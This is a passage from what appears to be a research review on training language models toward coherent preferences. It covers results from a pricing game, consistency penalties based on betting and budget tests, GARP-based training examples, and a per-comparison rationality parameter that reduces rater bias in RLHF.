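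The first agent rated the car that protects its passengers at 0 when riding with a relative and about 1 when riding with a coworker. Lu and colleagues attribute this change to self-interest, but the agent is in the car both times, so self-interest favours that car in both cases.

In the pricing task, two copies of an agent ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Both firms charge 1.47 if each maximizes its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if they maximize their joint profit. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and another mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. These are the average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

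| Prompt | Untuned GPT-4o | Self-interested agents | Moral agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Mentions undercutting | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |
| Difference | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Both trained agents reacted less to the change in prompt than GPT-4o did, which is some evidence of greater invariance. However, the moral agents' low prices contradict their utility function. A firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should move towards 1.93, because both firms earn more when they charge the same high price. An agent that gives this consideration any weight should therefore charge more than a purely self-interested one. Lu and colleagues interpret prices below 1.47 as consistent with moral reasoning, but that reading requires counting customers' interests, which the utility function used in training leaves out.

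Training on the 400 examples thus changed the model's behaviour well beyond the trained game, but the model did not apply the utility function there. Perhaps the moral agent learned a general association with fairness. The two agents' training sets also contained different payoffs, and only one model of each kind was trained, so the cause of any single difference between them is uncertain.

### Penalizing contradictions instead of choosing a preference

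A developer may want to make a model coherent without deciding what it should prefer. Andrews proposes doing this with training penalties that need no labelled answers. For one penalty, the developer asks the model a set of related questions, measures how badly the answers contradict each other, and adds that measure to the training loss. Theorems guarantee that the answers fit some set of beliefs or preferences exactly when the contradictions are gone.

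The simplest penalty is for probabilities. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, and let a bettor place a stake b_i on it at those odds, with a negative stake meaning a bet against the event. The penalty is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee whatever happens:

L(p) = max over stakes b of [min over outcomes of Σ b_i × (1{event i happens} − p_i)],

with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. A bettor who stakes half a dollar against each loses 20 cents on one bet and wins 30 cents on the other, whatever the weather. The penalty is therefore 0.10. It falls to zero if the model changes its answers to 60% and 40%, or to 10% and 90%. The training signal doesn't depend on how likely rain really is.

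For budget choices, the penalty is 1 − CCEI. The shopper in the earlier fruit example had a CCEI of 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2. If that shopper bought 3 apples and 3.5 pears when apples were cheap, and 3.5 apples and 3 pears when pears were cheap, the penalty would be 0.05. Because the penalty falls as choices become more consistent, training can reward partial improvement, whereas a pass-or-fail test would fail the shopper in both cases. Andrews also builds a penalty from Echenique and Saito's test of expected utility, which applies when someone divides money between payoffs that depend on which event occurs.

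The penalties can also cover invariance to wording. Andrews suggests describing the same problems in several ways and pooling the answers, so that a change of preference between wordings can count as a contradiction. Without pooling, a model could have a different coherent set of preferences for each wording without being penalized.

But a model can reach a penalty of zero by following a simple rule, such as always splitting the budget evenly. Andrews accepts that coherent preferences can be terrible, and intends the penalties to be used alongside other training signals. A developer would still have to check that the model had not become coherent by ignoring the question.

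Andrews reports no experiment on a language model, and the training results that the paper cites concern probabilities. Betz and Richardson found in 2023 that a model's judgments became more coherent after training on its own outputs. Kim and colleagues reduced drift in models' stated beliefs in 2026 by penalizing inconsistency. Chandak and colleagues rewarded correct forecasts in 2025 and found that contradictions between forecasts also became rarer, although the training had not targeted contradictions. Checkable rewards improved coherence in this case, but among beliefs rather than preferences.

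For preferences, Buchanan and Foster's consistency penalties come closest to a test, because several of them also compare a model's answers with each other. But Buchanan and Foster used the penalties alongside a chosen preference, so the result doesn't show what the penalties would do alone. Rawat noted in March 2026 that no study had run GARP tests on models trained with newer methods that relax RLHF's assumptions about raters.

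### Learning from coherent examples

Researchers can also train a model on coherent examples instead of penalizing contradictions. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev did this with Chronos-2, which forecasts series of numbers and is not a language model. They simulated 50,000 shoppers, each dividing 50 budgets among three goods. A program drew each division at random and kept it only if the shopper's purchases so far still satisfied GARP. The shoppers' preferences therefore varied widely but were all coherent.

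The researchers then gave the model 35 choices from each of 154 real people and had it predict their later choices. Training on the simulated shoppers reduced the prediction error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. The coherent training examples helped even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP.

Training on simulated shoppers improved forecasts for real ones, but forecasting shoppers' choices is a different goal from making a model's own choices coherent. A language model trained on such examples might likewise learn how shoppers respond to prices without making consistent choices itself. Aguiar and Kashaev prefer examples to Andrews's penalties partly because a penalty can interfere with training in unexpected ways and someone has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that the CCEI depends heavily on test design.

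### When raters pass on their biases

Preference training raises a different problem, because the target comes from raters who may be biased. Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that raters' choices follow the S-shaped curve from the first section, applied to the gap between two answers' scores. The steepness τ of that curve, often called the rationality parameter, is the same for every comparison. Suppose three raters in four say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. With τ = 1, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by ln 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards the wrong answer. A different fixed τ would change the size of the gap but not which answer is ahead.

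Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own τ. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias. Then

τ = σ(k × (θ − D)),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which τ equals one half, and k sets how sharply τ falls around it. D depends on the answer chosen and not only on the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in Linda's case keeps a high τ.

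For example, let k = 10 and θ = 0.5. If the judge gives the three biased choices a D of 0.72 each and the sound one a D of 0.28, then τ is about 0.1 for each biased choice and 0.9 for the sound one. When the two answers start with equal scores, each comparison moves the scores in proportion to its τ, so the three biased choices have a combined weight of 0.3, against 0.9 for the sound one. The best fit now scores the right answer about 1.7 higher than the wrong one.

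To test this, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They paired the least biased answer to each question with the most biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the more biased answer in a set share of cases. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, used it to train Mistral 7B by reinforcement learning, and tested the trained models on 2,900 held-out questions. The table shows how often these models gave the least biased answer.

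| Biased ratings for each sound one | Fixed τ = 1 | Adjusted τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The untuned model scored 42.4%. With three biased ratings for each sound one, adjusting τ instead of fixing it cut wrong answers from about 98% to 32%. Training with fixed τ amplified the bias, since a quarter of the ratings favoured the right answer but the model gave it less than 2% of the time. Other fixed values of τ did no better. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved from 45.8% untuned to 60.0% with adjusted τ.

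Almost all of the benefit depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the adjustment raised the share of right answers by over 80 percentage points compared with fixed τ. For the four it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The method also needs some correct answers in advance, which Horter and colleagues used to choose k and θ and to reverse the judge's verdicts on biases that it systematically got backwards.

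The effect carried over only weakly to new questions from another source. A model trained on a separate set of about 200 questions answered 44.3% of the larger set's anchoring questions correctly, compared with 37.7% for the untuned model. Both scores were below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, since each question offered two answers. The raters were simulated, and real raters' biases may be harder to detect.

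This remedy suits questions like the Linda problem, which have a right answer. For gambles, it could replace the raters' preferences with the judge's, for example if the judge treated every choice of a certain $3,000 over a gamble with a higher expected value as a bias. A judge that sees one comparison at a time also can't detect the certainty effect, because choosing a certain $3,000 in one comparison and a small chance of $4,000 in another are each reasonable on their own.
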